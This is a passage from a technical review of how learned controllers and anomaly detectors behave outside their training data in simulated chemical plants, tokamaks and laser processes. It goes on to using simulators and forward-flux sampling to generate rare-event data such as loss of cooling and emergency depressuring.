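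The more dependable remedy is to add the hidden quantity to $z_t$ as a label. Engineers can usually find the catalyst batch, the feed delivery and the list of open bypasses on paper or in another database. A new batch is then off-support from its first minute, before any sensor reading changes. *TARD* (2025), a fault-detection method, also separates operating parameters from sensor readings, and adapts continuously to changes in each. Automatic adaptation is useful for detecting faults but risky for an envelope, because the boundary would gradually move to include whatever the plant was doing.

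### From simulators to working plants

Most of the figures above come from simulations, and detection rates do not carry over well to real equipment. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from an operating sodium facility, with the same kinds of artificial disturbance added to both. With limits that allowed 0.1% false alarms, the classical statistical methods caught every case of six of the seven types of moderate disturbance on the simulator. On the real plant, the rates fell by varying amounts, and the neural detectors had the lowest rates. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other, so a simulator can help in choosing a measure but not in predicting how often it will work.

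Blakely also describes a benchmark in which Hartung and colleagues ran 30 methods on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and two real pilot plants. Scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. Even within the simulator, a detector trained in one operating mode may not work in another, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) points out.

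A plant can run a modest test on its own records by building the envelope without the data from one regime, then checking that data against it. The engineers of the invented plant could leave out both startups and count how many of the 8,640 startup minutes fall outside the envelope. If long stretches when the reactor was half full and catalyst was still being added fall inside it, the measure is too loose or is missing a variable such as the reactor level.

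## What simulation experiments show when a learned controller leaves its data

Testing withheld startups against a training envelope shows whether the envelope would flag a startup, but not how the controller would behave during one. Few plant managers would let the controller run a real startup to find out, so most of the evidence comes from simulated processes, where a runaway reaction does no physical damage. Offline reinforcement learning is the hardest case because its controllers search for high-scoring actions, and the training records may contain nothing similar to the actions they find.

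### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

The fitted value function $Q(x,u)$ is also called a critic. Many methods fit it by minimising, over all the records, the squared error

$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') - Q(x,u) \right)^2$$

Each record holds a state $x$, an action $u$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $x'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum runs over every action the controller could take in the next state, including those never tried there.

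Suppose that 110 settings of a cooling valve are equally good. The critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the ten settings the historian covers and 10 for the other hundred. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high among the ten and about 25 too high among the hundred. The highest estimate overall will nearly always be for a setting with no data.

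The error then spreads, because the inflated estimate becomes the target for the step before it. A controller that learns by trial and error takes the overrated action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate, but one trained only on stored records never gets that correction. According to Durkin and colleagues, the techniques that stabilise ordinary reinforcement learning reduce this overestimation only slightly.

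Implicit Q-learning, a leading offline method, avoids the maximum. It estimates the value $V(x)$ of a state from recorded actions alone, by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i \left( Q(x_i,u_i) - V(x_i) \right)^2, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } Q(x_i,u_i) > V(x_i) \\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest of those values. If operators used two settings equally often in some state, one worth 0 and the other worth 10, then $\tau = 0.9$ gives $V = 9$. The method uses $V$ in place of the maximum, then trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose estimated value exceeds $V$. Behaviour cloning, which is simpler, copies all the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, so it also learns slow or clumsy operation.

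### HOFLON

HOFLON comes from Imperial College London and Shell. Durkin and colleagues fit its critic directly to the discounted rewards that followed each recorded action. No maximum enters the training, so overestimates cannot spread from step to step. They can still mislead the search at run time, when the controller chooses

$$u_k = \arg\max_{u} \left[ Q(x_k,u) - \lambda_1 \phi(x_k,u) - \lambda_2 \lVert u - u_{k-1} \rVert^2 \right]$$

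Here $\phi$ is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the logged states and actions. The autoencoder is adversarial, meaning it is trained against a second network to make its compressed codes follow a normal distribution. The last term penalizes abrupt moves. Both penalties are soft, so a high enough predicted reward can outweigh them.

In the first test, the controller starts up a simulated polymerisation reactor. Every half hour for 100 hours, it sets the initiator feed and the coolant temperature to raise the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg/m³ and hold the reactor at 350 K. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it warms, so it can run away. The training data are 100 simulated startups, or 20,000 rows, controlled by two simple feedback loops with randomly varied tuning. The critic is a tree ensemble with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward five hours away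 counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

| Controller | Total reward, mean ± standard deviation | Polymer tracking error | Temperature tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged feedback loops | 10,135 ± 1,561 | 0.222 | 0.006 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 10,583 ± 86 | 0.242 | 0.004 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 ± 139 | 0.187 | 0.003 |

Each row covers 100 runs. HOFLON's average also beat the best logged startup, which scored 12,327 according to *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*. The controller can do this because it makes a new choice at each step and can combine good parts of different logged runs.

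The second test simulates a grade change on a paper machine, from 64 g/m² paper with 7% ash to 102 g/m² paper with 17% ash. The controller sets the stock flow, filler flow, steam pressure and machine speed. HOFLON kept ash and moisture closer to target than the logged loops or implicit Q-learning did, but it did slightly worse on paper weight.

The paper-machine rewards are harder to trust. The published means and standard deviations for the logged loops and implicit Q-learning are identical to those in the reactor test, probably because of a copying error. The simulator is also linear, so a given change in steam pressure has the same effect in every state, and a controller that leaves the data encounters no new dynamics. The logs cover only one of the 42 possible transitions between the machine's seven grades.

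### Taking the penalty away

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* reuses the reactor startups to test what HOFLON's autoencoder penalty contributes. The logged coolant temperatures span less than 4% of the range that the controller can use. Some of the tests replace both the tree critic and the autoencoder with a Gaussian process, which supplies a predicted reward $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$. The controller then maximises

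$$\mu(x,u) - \kappa\,\sigma(x,u)$$

less the same small penalty on moves. With $\kappa = 0$ it ignores its own uncertainty, and a larger $\kappa$ makes it more cautious. The study tried two kernels, the squared-exponential, which assumes a very smooth function, and the Matérn-5/2, which allows a rougher one.

Every configuration had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five separately trained critics with three sequences of measurement noise. A run counts as failed if its total reward is below 6,000. Four of the 100 logged startups also scored below that.

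| Critic | Penalty for unfamiliar actions | Failed runs | Lowest reward | Highest temperature (K) | Off-support, first 20 h | Off-support, after 20 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | None | 4 of 15 | −2,782 | 374.7 | 45% | 0% |
| Trees | Autoencoder, published weight | 0 of 15 | 12,411 | 363.6 | 35% | 0% |
| Trees | Autoencoder, 10,000 times the weight | 0 of 15 | 13,013 | 356.8 | 22% | 0% |
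| Matérn | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 13 of 15 | −261,752 | 567.7 | 80% | 100% |
| Matérn | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,398 | 355.7 | 7.5% | 0% |
| Squared-exponential | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 15 of 15 | 3,703 | 359.6 | 80% | 100% |
| Squared-exponential | Autoencoder, published weight | 15 of 15 | −38,964 | 552.6 | 80% | 100% |
| Squared-exponential | Autoencoder, 10,000 times the weight | 13 of 15 | 2,932 | 377.9 | 80% | 100% |
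| Squared-exponential | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,327 | 355.8 | 48% | 0.6% |

The off-support columns give medians. In the four failed runs with the tree critic, the polymer concentration overshot its target and the temperature peaked at 367–375 K. With the Matérn critic, the controller set the coolant to 400 K, its upper limit, after about ten hours, and the reactor ran away, with peaks of 553–568 K. This critic is a Gaussian process, which predicts the average training reward for any action far from its data. At that point in the startup, the average was evidently as high as any reward predicted for settings closer to the data. With $\kappa = 3$, the controller avoids 400 K because $\sigma$ is large there.

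The share of steps spent outside the data poorly predicts which runs failed. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the Matérn controller spent 42% of the first 20 hours outside the data, nearly as much as the unpenalised trees, and none of its runs failed. The share fell to 32% at $\kappa = 1$ and 20% at $\kappa = 2$, again without failures. This measure doesn't account for how far outside the data the steps were or what the plant did there.

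With the squared-exponential critic and a $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 2, the controller was typically off-support the whole time after hour 20. For $\kappa$ up to 1, it also moved the coolant by several kelvin at nearly every step, yet its rewards were high because the reward has no penalty for moving the coolant. The simulator's equations hold equally well inside and outside the logged range, and the same behaviour might not have earned high rewards on a real plant.

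Zero failures in 15 runs is only weak evidence of a low failure rate. By the same 95% bound that applies to startups without an upset, 15 independent runs without a failure are compatible with a failure chance of up to 18%. These runs were not independent, because they shared five critics. If the outcome depends mostly on the critic, the sample size is effectively five and the bound rises to 45%. The value $\kappa = 3$ was also chosen using the squared-exponential critics on the same three noise sequences used for the final results.

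Some of the successful runs had a smaller defect. The squared-exponential controller with $\kappa = 3$ settled 2.0 K above the temperature set-point. An ordinary feedback loop removes such an offset by accumulating the error, but the Gaussian-process critics did not receive the accumulated errors as inputs. Plant engineers take offset-free tracking and guaranteed stability for granted, but Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that standard formulations of reinforcement learning do not in themselves provide either.

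### Accurate on the logs, unsafe in the loop

The critics' accuracy on held-out data did not predict these failures. The five tree critics differed only in a random seed, and each explained between 99.26% and 99.27% of the variance in its validation data. When the controller had no penalty, one critic failed with all three noise sequences, another failed with one, and the other three never failed. The validation rows came from the same runs as the training rows, which inflates the score.

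The stricter test of holding out whole runs did little to distinguish the two kinds of Gaussian process, which explained 97.8% and 97.9% of the variance. But at $\kappa = 1$, one controller stayed entirely within the data after hour 20, while the other typically stayed entirely outside. The kernel may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two versions were also trained differently.

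Held-out logs come from the old controller, so they test the critic only on states and actions that the old controller produced. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes the general problem that once a network trained offline starts controlling a system, its actions change the distribution of states from the one it was trained on. An optimiser makes this worse because it favours actions whose value the model overestimates.

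The same gap appears one layer above the controller, where an optimiser sets a plant's steady operating point. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, trained networks on data from a simulated vinyl acetate plant that has a single most profitable operating point. Their hybrid models kept the known mass balances and used networks only for the reaction rates, while their other models were neural networks throughout. Both kinds reproduced the measurements accurately, but an optimiser searching them found many false optima. The worst hybrid model would have cost the plant close to 30% of its profit, and the worst pure network over 50%.

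Retraining either model from a new random start barely changed its predictions of the measurements. Agreement between several networks is a common measure of confidence, but here it would have been misleading. Dake and colleagues also started training from weights that gave the correct optimum, and even with noise-free data, training moved the model to a substantially worse optimum.

More training can even make a network a worse controller, as *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) found in a test on a simulated population of neurons. A simple linear model that kept re-estimating itself did better. The proposed explanation is a hidden change in how strongly the system responds to its input, much like a change of catalyst activity in a reactor.

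One remedy is to retrain the network on data collected while it runs in the control loop. In *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026), a network estimated a simulated fluid flow from sensors on the wall, and the control loop that used these estimates became unstable. Constraining the network's output stabilised the loop but left it operating in flow states outside the training set. Several rounds of retraining on those states brought performance close to that of a controller with access to the true flow. Collecting the new data took no extra effort because the simulator recorded the true flow throughout, but a plant would have to run the unsatisfactory controller to collect them.

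### A penalty is only as strong as its scale

HOFLON's autoencoder penalty prevented failures even though it was very small compared with the critic's estimates. In one logged startup state, the tree critic's estimates varied by 247 across the possible actions, while the penalty at its published weight varied by 0.024, about ten thousand times less. The penalty could still have an effect because a tree ensemble gives exactly the same estimate to whole blocks of actions, and when actions tie, even a tiny penalty can determine which one is chosen. Paired runs with and without the penalty differed from the first move.

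The same autoencoder penalty at the same weight made the squared-exponential critic more dangerous. Without it, the controller drifted into states where the critic gave every action the same estimate. The separate penalty on changing the control setting then kept the last setting in place, and the polymer concentration settled near 84 kg/m³, a mild failure. With the autoencoder penalty added, reconstruction error became the only term that favoured one new action over another, but the autoencoder had no training data in those states either, and all 15 reactors ran away.

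An engineer could also accidentally weaken a penalty based on reconstruction error by changing the units of the reward. If the reward for the invented polymer plant changes from profit in euros to profit in cents, the critic's estimates grow a hundredfold while the reconstruction error stays the same, so the penalty loses 99% of its relative strength. The $\sigma$ of a Gaussian process avoids this problem because it grows with the reward. In the reactor study, $\kappa\sigma$ ranged from 32 to 1,411 across the actions in that logged state, enough to outweigh the critic's estimates.

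A $\kappa$ that suits one critic may not suit another. The Matérn critic needed only 0.5 to avoid failures, while the squared-exponential critic needed 3 to stay within the data after startup. If the model is well calibrated, $\kappa = 3$ gives a 99.87% chance that the expected reward of any one action is above its cautious estimate. But that percentage does not apply to the action the controller chooses, because the controller compares several hundred actions and picks the one with the highest estimate.

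### Correcting an action after the policy proposes it

Engineers can also leave the learned policy alone and adjust its output. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, did this on nearly the same reactor, with a startup and grade changes in both directions. They trained a second network to predict a cost $c(x,u)$, the distance of polymer concentration and temperature from their set-points. At each step, the controller moves the proposed action a little way downhill:

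$$u \leftarrow u - \eta \, \nabla_u c(x,u)$$

The cost network is built to be convex in the action, so any local minimum of the predicted cost is also a global minimum. Convexity also gives some protection outside the data. If the predicted cost is rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it must keep rising at least as steeply beyond them. But if it is still falling at the edge, nothing in the model stops the correction from moving the action further out.

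| Controller | Startup | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged feedback loops | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The scores are averages on a scale where the worst logged run gets 0 and the best gets 100. Correction greatly improved behaviour cloning in the upward grade change, where the policy had copied the sluggish runs that made up most of the logs. It improved implicit Q-learning little on average, although the worst startup score rose from 72.7 to 81.1.

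The convex network predicted cost less accurately than an ordinary network of the same size. In the upward grade change, it explained 73% of the variance in cost, compared with 99% for the ordinary network, but it reduced the cost more steadily. The ordinary network's predictions depended mostly on the state and hardly on the action, so the slopes of its predicted cost with respect to the action were small and erratic. The two networks often gave opposite directions for adjusting the coolant.

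The term "safety layer" overstates what this correction does. Its objective function includes neither a temperature limit nor a measure of distance from the training data, so it steers the reactor towards its set-points whether or not the data cover the states along the way.

These results also cast some doubt on HOFLON's lead over implicit Q-learning, because the HOFLON study may have tested a weak version of implicit Q-learning. On the same scale of 0 to 100, using the worst and best logged runs from the follow-up, that version would score only about 73 for the startup. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies define the reward differently, and one built the policy from neural networks while the other used trees.

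### Experiments that withhold a regime

In the reactor studies, the controllers trained on the same kind of operation they later had to perform. A few recent experiments leave a whole kind of operation out of the training data, although most of them involve machines other than chemical plants.

The cleanest experiment simulates laser heating of steel. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) used a network as the model inside a predictive controller that has to keep the peak temperature of a simulated plate between 760 and 800 K. They trained one network on 320 simulations in which the laser followed smooth paths. They trained a second network also on 320 simulations, but in 40% of them the laser followed paths full of sharp corners, where it turns back into metal it has just heated. They then tested the controller with each network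 on a path that was in neither data set, a diagonal with a sharp reversal.

| Test on the unseen path | Trained on smooth paths | Trained with corners |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, random laser power | 13.0 K | 14.2 K |
| Largest excess over the 800 K limit, in the loop | 51.1 K | 1.4 K |
| Control steps above the limit | 22 | 1 |

The network trained without corners scored slightly better on the usual offline test. At the reversal, however, it underestimated the temperature by up to 91 K, so the forecast stayed within the limit and the controller left the power on. In random test runs, the metal is seldom already near 800 K at a corner, but it is at every corner when a controller holds the temperature near the limit.

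With the number of simulations fixed, adding corners also raised the prediction error on the familiar paths by 59% and 78%, and the controller now exceeded the limit on those paths by up to 5.8 K. Halilovic and colleagues removed these violations by giving the controller a limit 13 K lower. They set this margin from errors on familiar data, and it would have been much too small to prevent the 51 K overshoot.

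Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, varied the coverage of the training data for a simulated tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Their narrowest data set had one set of physical parameters and one target for the plasma current. As this data set grew from 500 to 5,000 simulated runs, the network's error on similar runs fell from 0.345 to 0.135, but its error on other conditions rose from 0.960 to 1.060. A plant that adds another five years of steady running to its training set could see the same effect.

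With the broadest data set, which varied both the parameters and the target, errors on the full range of conditions fell at every step, but the resulting controller was not the most durable. When Shi and colleagues ran each controller under six conditions, the one from the broadest data completed five runs but lost the plasma 43% of the way through the sixth. Another controller, whose model had almost twice the prediction error, also completed five and lasted for 94% of the sixth. With only one trained controller per data set, the difference in durability could be luck. The results at least show that neither prediction error nor the number of completed runs is enough to rank controllers.

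*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a real machine, the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. Researchers used a learned model to plan rampdowns, the controlled shutdown of the plasma. One test used a scenario for which the training data contained no TCV rampdowns, though it did contain rampdowns from other scenarios, and the study describes the step as a small extrapolation. The team calculated its forecast range before the experiment, and the measurements from one discharge largely fell inside it. Another discharge brought events that the model did not include, but these did not end in a sudden loss of the plasma. For a chemical plant, the nearest equivalent would be shutting down from a new grade after many shutdowns from old ones.

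Feed switches pose a different problem, because the network's inputs may not reflect the change. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026), a network helps to optimise a unit that captures gas on a solid under pressure. All 11,000 training samples have fresh sorbent and a feed with 40% carbon dioxide, and neither the sorbent's condition nor the feed's composition is an input. If the feed changes, the original network therefore still gives the same predictions for the same settings. The study retrains the network when a trigger detects a change, so the unit runs for a while on the wrong model.

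Adding physics to a learned model does not always make it accurate outside its training range. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compares several models under such conditions. The errors of a recurrent network and a hybrid model rose sharply when the control inputs followed an unfamiliar, sparse pattern. The purely physical model performed equally poorly inside and outside the range.

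### What the reactor experiments leave untested

A test described as a "startup" may still fall within the controller's training data. In an early example, *Recurrent Neural Network-based Model Predictive Control for Continuous Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Wong, Li and Wang, 2018) reported good control in a startup and in recovery from an upset. The training data stepped the reactor temperature up past the point of best yield and back down, at several flow rates, so they covered both sides of the yield peak, including the conditions where the two tests began. This is a sensible way to train a network on a simulator, but no operator would run a real plant this way just to collect data.

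HOFLON and its follow-up trained their controllers entirely on startups, and the data lacked only certain actions. Their results therefore concern a controller that tries new coolant temperatures during a familiar operation. They do not show what would happen if a controller trained only on steady running had to start the plant.

The amount of data is also generous, since the invented plant, at two startups every five years, would need 250 years to record 100 of them. All the simulated startups begin with a reactor already full of solvent and monomer at 350 K, so they omit purging, filling and warming up, and no transmitter reads off-scale. The controller also receives noise-free values for the concentrations of initiator and radicals, the short-lived molecules that carry the reaction. Few plants measure radicals. In the follow-up, every run has the same starting state and physical parameters,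 and only the measurement noise varies. None of the 15-run comparisons includes a fouled cooling jacket or a more active batch of initiator, either of which could change the result.

Two further experiments would come much closer to the conditions in a plant. One would repeat the comparison with 50, 20, 5 and 2 logged startups. The other would train a critic on steady running and grade changes, then test it on a startup. The simulator, the data and the trained critics are public, so neither would take much work. However, the follow-up used five held-out runs to check its critics and set its off-support limit. With only two logged startups, holding out even one would leave a single startup for training.

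## Filling the gaps with simulated data

A simulator could produce a hundred startups in days, while the hypothetical plant would take centuries to go through that many. Engineers can also simulate events that no plant would cause deliberately to collect data, such as a loss of cooling water halfway through a startup. If the simulated events are realistic enough, engineers can extend the training envelope to regimes they would otherwise have to guard against.

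A dynamic simulator uses equations for mass, energy and reaction to calculate how levels, temperatures and pressures change over time. An operator-training simulator connects such a model to a copy of the plant's control system so that crews can practise startups and trips. A hybrid model keeps the mass and energy balances but fits the uncertain parts, such as reaction rates, to plant data. Those fitted parts have the same gaps as that data, so a reaction rate fitted between 75 and 85 °C may be wrong at 120 °C.

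Durkin and colleagues prefer to train on plant records because, they argue, simulators do not reproduce realistic plant behaviour, run slowly, and cost so much to build and maintain that most processes will never have a detailed one. The cost depends on the task, though. *HydDown* (Andreasen, 2021) describes a free, fast program for simulating the filling and emptying of a single gas vessel, and a site with a good training simulator has already paid for most of what it needs. The objection about realism is harder to answer, and simulators are least realistic in the regimes where simulated data would be most useful.

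### Generating the events

For the invented plant, the work might go as follows:

1. The engineers choose regimes from the hazard study, starting with the rows that the coverage matrix marks as absent, such as loss of cooling water.
2. They list what could differ from one event to the next. For loss of cooling water, this includes the reactor's temperature and level, the grade, the catalyst activity, how fast the water fails and how soon somebody cuts the feed.
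3. A program runs every combination and logs each action and failure with its time. Three values for each of the six items make 729 runs. If each run covers four hours and the simulator runs at ten times real speed, one computer needs about 12 days.
4. The engineers degrade the results to match what the historian would have stored. Temperatures stop at 60 °C, some readings freeze, and the valve command replaces the valve position.
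5. They test the simulator, and then the controller trained on its data, against real events that they did not use to adjust either one.

In *A formula for accelerating autonomous anomaly detection*, Dix, Kloepper and colleagues describe a system that ABB and the simulation company Corys built for the third step. It links Corys's process simulator to ABB's control-system simulator, which runs the same control logic, alarms and safety logic as a real plant. A program called the experiment controller reads a plan of set-point changes and equipment failures, starts the simulation from different initial states, carries out the plan and stores the data with a log of its actions. The log provides the event labels that plant historians often lack.

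The demonstration used a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. An autoencoder learned the trends of normal operation, and its reconstruction error rose above the alarm threshold when a simulated valve began to leak and returned to normal when the leak was removed. The vendors, who wrote this account themselves, report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They used the simulated failures only to test the autoencoder, not to train it. Dix and colleagues call the simulated data "remarkably similar" to a real plant's but show no comparison, and they propose simulating a customer's plant next.

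### Sampling unlikely paths

A planned list of failures covers only those that somebody thought of. Ordinary fluctuations can also push a plant into an abnormal state, but so rarely that a simulator might run for weeks without showing it. Forward-flux sampling shortens the search by placing a series of interfaces between the initial and final states, so that the simulation only has to get from one interface to the next. *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009) reviews the method's use in physics.

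Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Rare Safety and Reliability Events Using Forward-Flux Sampling*, applied the method to a simulated stirred-tank reactor with a heat-producing reaction. The reactor normally runs at about 800 K, but random noise in the feed concentration can make it lose its reaction and go cold. They put the interfaces at 650, 580, 510, 440 and 370 K, and proceeded as follows:

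1. Run the reactor from its normal state, and save its temperature and concentration each time it cools to 650 K. About 100 such crossings are enough.
2. Start about 100 short runs from randomly chosen saved points, each with fresh noise, and count how many reach 580 K within about ten minutes.
3. Save the points where those runs crossed 580 K, start new runs from them, and repeat down to 370 K.

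If $r_1$ is the rate at which the normal reactor cools to 650 K, and $p_i$ is the share of runs that complete stage $i$, the rate of going cold is

$$k = r_1 \prod_{i=1}^{4} p_i$$

Suppose each of the four stages has a probability of 0.1. The whole path then has a probability of $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 short runs per stage, about 100 succeed at each stage, so each estimate of $p_i$ has a standard error of about 9.5% of its value. If the stages are independent, the product has a standard error of about 19%. The same precision would take about 280,000 complete runs, compared with 4,000 short ones.

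Where direct simulation was feasible, the method agreed with it fairly well. The times below are converted from the published rates. The residence time is the average time material spends in the reactor.

| Residence time (min) | Chance of going cold after reaching 650 K | Mean time to go cold, staged | Mean time to go cold, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 5.0 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 0.51 | 2.8% | 20 hours | 21 hours |
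| 0.52 | 0.95% | 3.7 days | 3.4 days |
| 0.53 | 0.34% | 23 days | Too slow to compute |

For the last row, a hundred direct runs would have had to cover more than six years of reactor time. Sudarshan and colleagues write that staging cut the search from weeks to a few minutes.

An event that happens every 23 days is not rare by plant standards, and the figure depends heavily on how much noise the simulation adds. Based on the line the study fitted to noisier cases, doubling the noise variance would shorten the interval to about 17 hours. The paths may be useful training data even when the rates are wrong, but a plant that wants to use the rates has to measure its own feed noise first.

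The choice of interfaces matters too. With a strong temperature controller, none of the runs got from 440 K to 370 K, so the whole product was zero. The team had to move the last interface to 390 K and add two more before it. *Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry* (2025) warns that the method can be less accurate if the variable that marks progress is poorly chosen. Temperature would be a poor choice for a reactor in which unreacted monomer builds up while the temperature stays normal.

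### Learning how close the danger is

Each saved point also has a committer probability, which is the chance that a run started there ends in the abnormal state. It can be calculated backwards from the last interface. If ten runs start from a point and three reach the next interface, at points with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the starting point has a probability of $(0.2+0.3+0.4)/10 = 0.09$. A model fitted to these values can estimate this probability from live readings.

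Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, compared eight algorithms on this task. They used the same kind of reactor and a simulated polystyrene reactor, which can drift into either an unsafe hot state or an unproductive cold one. The simulations covered seven or eight settings of a variable that operators could change in response to an alarm, such as a feed rate, so the fitted model also estimates how each setting alters the danger, which is information a learned controller would need too.

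The number and reliability of alarms made up 60% of the score, the accuracy of the predicted probability 12.5%, and computing time the rest. CatBoost, a tree ensemble, had the best average rank over the five data sets. It also came first when the comparison was repeated with 500 random sets of weights, ahead of two other tree ensembles and an ordinary neural network. However, a nearest-neighbour method scored best on the first reactor, and a linear model scored best on one of the polystyrene data sets despite its poor accuracy.

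These rankings are weak evidence of performance on a real plant. Sudarshan and Seider acknowledge that their reactor models are simplified and that feed concentration was the only source of variation. They split the points at random into training and test sets, so a test point can come from the same branching run as its training neighbours. They also discarded points whose probability was far from the average at their interface. Much of that scatter is sampling noise, but temperature may be a poor predictor of the danger at some of those points.

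Anyone who reuses such data to train a controller should keep the runs that failed to reach the next interface. A network trained only on the successful runs will learn that a reactor at 510 K always goes cold. The branches also share their early history, so a thousand end points that came from one crossing at 650 K are closer to one independent event than to a thousand.

### Depressuring as a modelling problem

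The main objection to filling gaps with simulated data is that simulators are least tested in the regimes where plant data are missing, because testing them would require data from the same rare events. Emergency depressuring, for example, is hard to simulate. Liquid boils, gas and liquid may leave the vessel together, and the flow can choke, reaching a maximum that lowering the downstream pressure cannot increase. The gas left in the vessel cools as it expands, while the vessel wall heats it.

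Richardson and Saville (1992), in *Blowdown of Vessels and Pipelines*, call a complete model of blowdown "effectively impossible". Their program, BLOWDOWN, includes only the effects that experiments had shown to matter. In one of their examples, a large vessel containing mostly methane starts at 110 bar and 5 °C. During blowdown, the gas cools to about −45 °C and the inside of the vessel wall cools to about −30 °C.

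The reply to the objection is that mass and energy are conserved in an emergency as much as in steady running. For a vessel holding a mass $M$ with internal energy $U$,

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -\dot m, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = -\dot m\,h + \dot Q$$

where $\dot m$ is the outflow, $h$ is the enthalpy (the energy that each kilogram carries out) and $\dot Q$ is the heat coming from the wall. A network fitted to steady running has no such constraint. But the balances do not supply $\dot m$, $h$ or $\dot Q$. Those come from formulas for flow, fluid properties and heat transfer, which rest on experiments of their own.

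When nitrogen at 150 bar and 17 °C drops to 10 bar, the ideal-gas equations put the remaining gas at about −139 °C if the wall supplies no heat. If the wall supplies enough heat, the gas stays at 17 °C. Both results satisfy the balances. *Non-adiabatic Blowdown Model* reports that both simple assumptions reproduce the pressure well, but neither predicts the temperature well.

Better models narrow the range considerably. On test vessels, BLOWDOWN's predictions were typically within 3 K of the measurements, and the program has no adjustable parameters, so this agreement cannot come from tuning. Richardson and Saville (1995), in *Blowdown of Onshore and Offshore Installations*, compared it with full-scale tests, including one on an offshore platform with twelve depressuring valves. The predicted pressures were very close, and most wall temperatures were within about 5 K. Agreement was bad in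 some of the flare pipework, probably because the program left out supersonic flow, which can persist for about 100 metres and make the pipe much colder than predicted.

A simulation plan should also vary the size of the event. In their calculations for the same platform, depressuring one of the three production trains (parallel sets of equipment) would make the flare system about 20 K colder than depressuring all three, because the smaller flow creates less back-pressure and the gas expands and cools more. A data set containing only full depressurings would miss this colder case.

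The tests don't have to come from the plant's own history. When the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, a gas line connected to it ruptured, and instruments at the far end recorded the falling pressure. Richardson and Saville used that record to check their program. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than it seems, because many were checked against the same experiments. According to *Modelling the blowdown of pressure vessels* (2025), many academic and commercial programs rely on tests from Imperial College and the Spadeadam site. *Detailed 3-D Dynamic Analysis of Depressurizing Vessels* used vessel data published in 1992 and 1994.

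For the invented reactor, the reply covers the pressure better than the temperature. The published tests used nitrogen, carbon dioxide and light hydrocarbons, while the reactor holds a viscous liquid that may foam and can keep reacting. Data from its one real depressuring can't settle whether the simulation is accurate, because the temperature transmitters read no lower than 60 °C. Matching the 15 recorded pressures would support the simulated pressure but would hardly test the temperature. Even a transmitter with a wider range might respond too slowly. In one gas-plant test, the measured temperature probably lagged the actual gas temperature by a few minutes because the sensor sat in a metal pocket.

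### When a simulated event counts as coverage

The nuclear industry offers a useful precedent because its simulators have to cover accidents that almost never happen. The *ATHLET CD Validation Report* (2026), from the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, covers a program that simulates severe reactor accidents. It sets out matrices of validation tests and compares the current release's calculations with nine tests and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A chemical plant could do the same on a smaller scale by listing the physical effects that matter in each missing regime and the real measurements that test each one.

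A simulated event should count as coverage only if real measurements have tested the effects that determine its outcome, on similar materials and over a similar range. The measurements must also cover the quantities that the controller uses or must keep within limits. Where a formula is uncertain, such as the one for heat from the wall, the engineers should repeat the simulation across the formula's plausible range and check that the controller works in every run.

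| Simulated regime in the invented plant | Evidence for the simulator | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency depressuring, pressure only | Full-scale tests elsewhere, and 15 readings from the plant's own event | Simulated, tested |
| Startup after planned shutdown | One startup on the present catalyst, from a different initial state | Simulated, partly tested |
| Loss of cooling water | Steady running, and laboratory measurements of the reaction at high temperature | Simulated, partly tested |
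| Emergency depressuring, wall temperature | Tests elsewhere on other fluids | Simulated, untested |

Only runs with the first mark should widen the training envelope. Partly tested runs can still go into the training data, and some controllers trained in simulators now run real equipment. But the regime those runs simulate should keep its entry in the hazard study and its planned response. Untested runs are still useful for finding which measurements the plant lacks.

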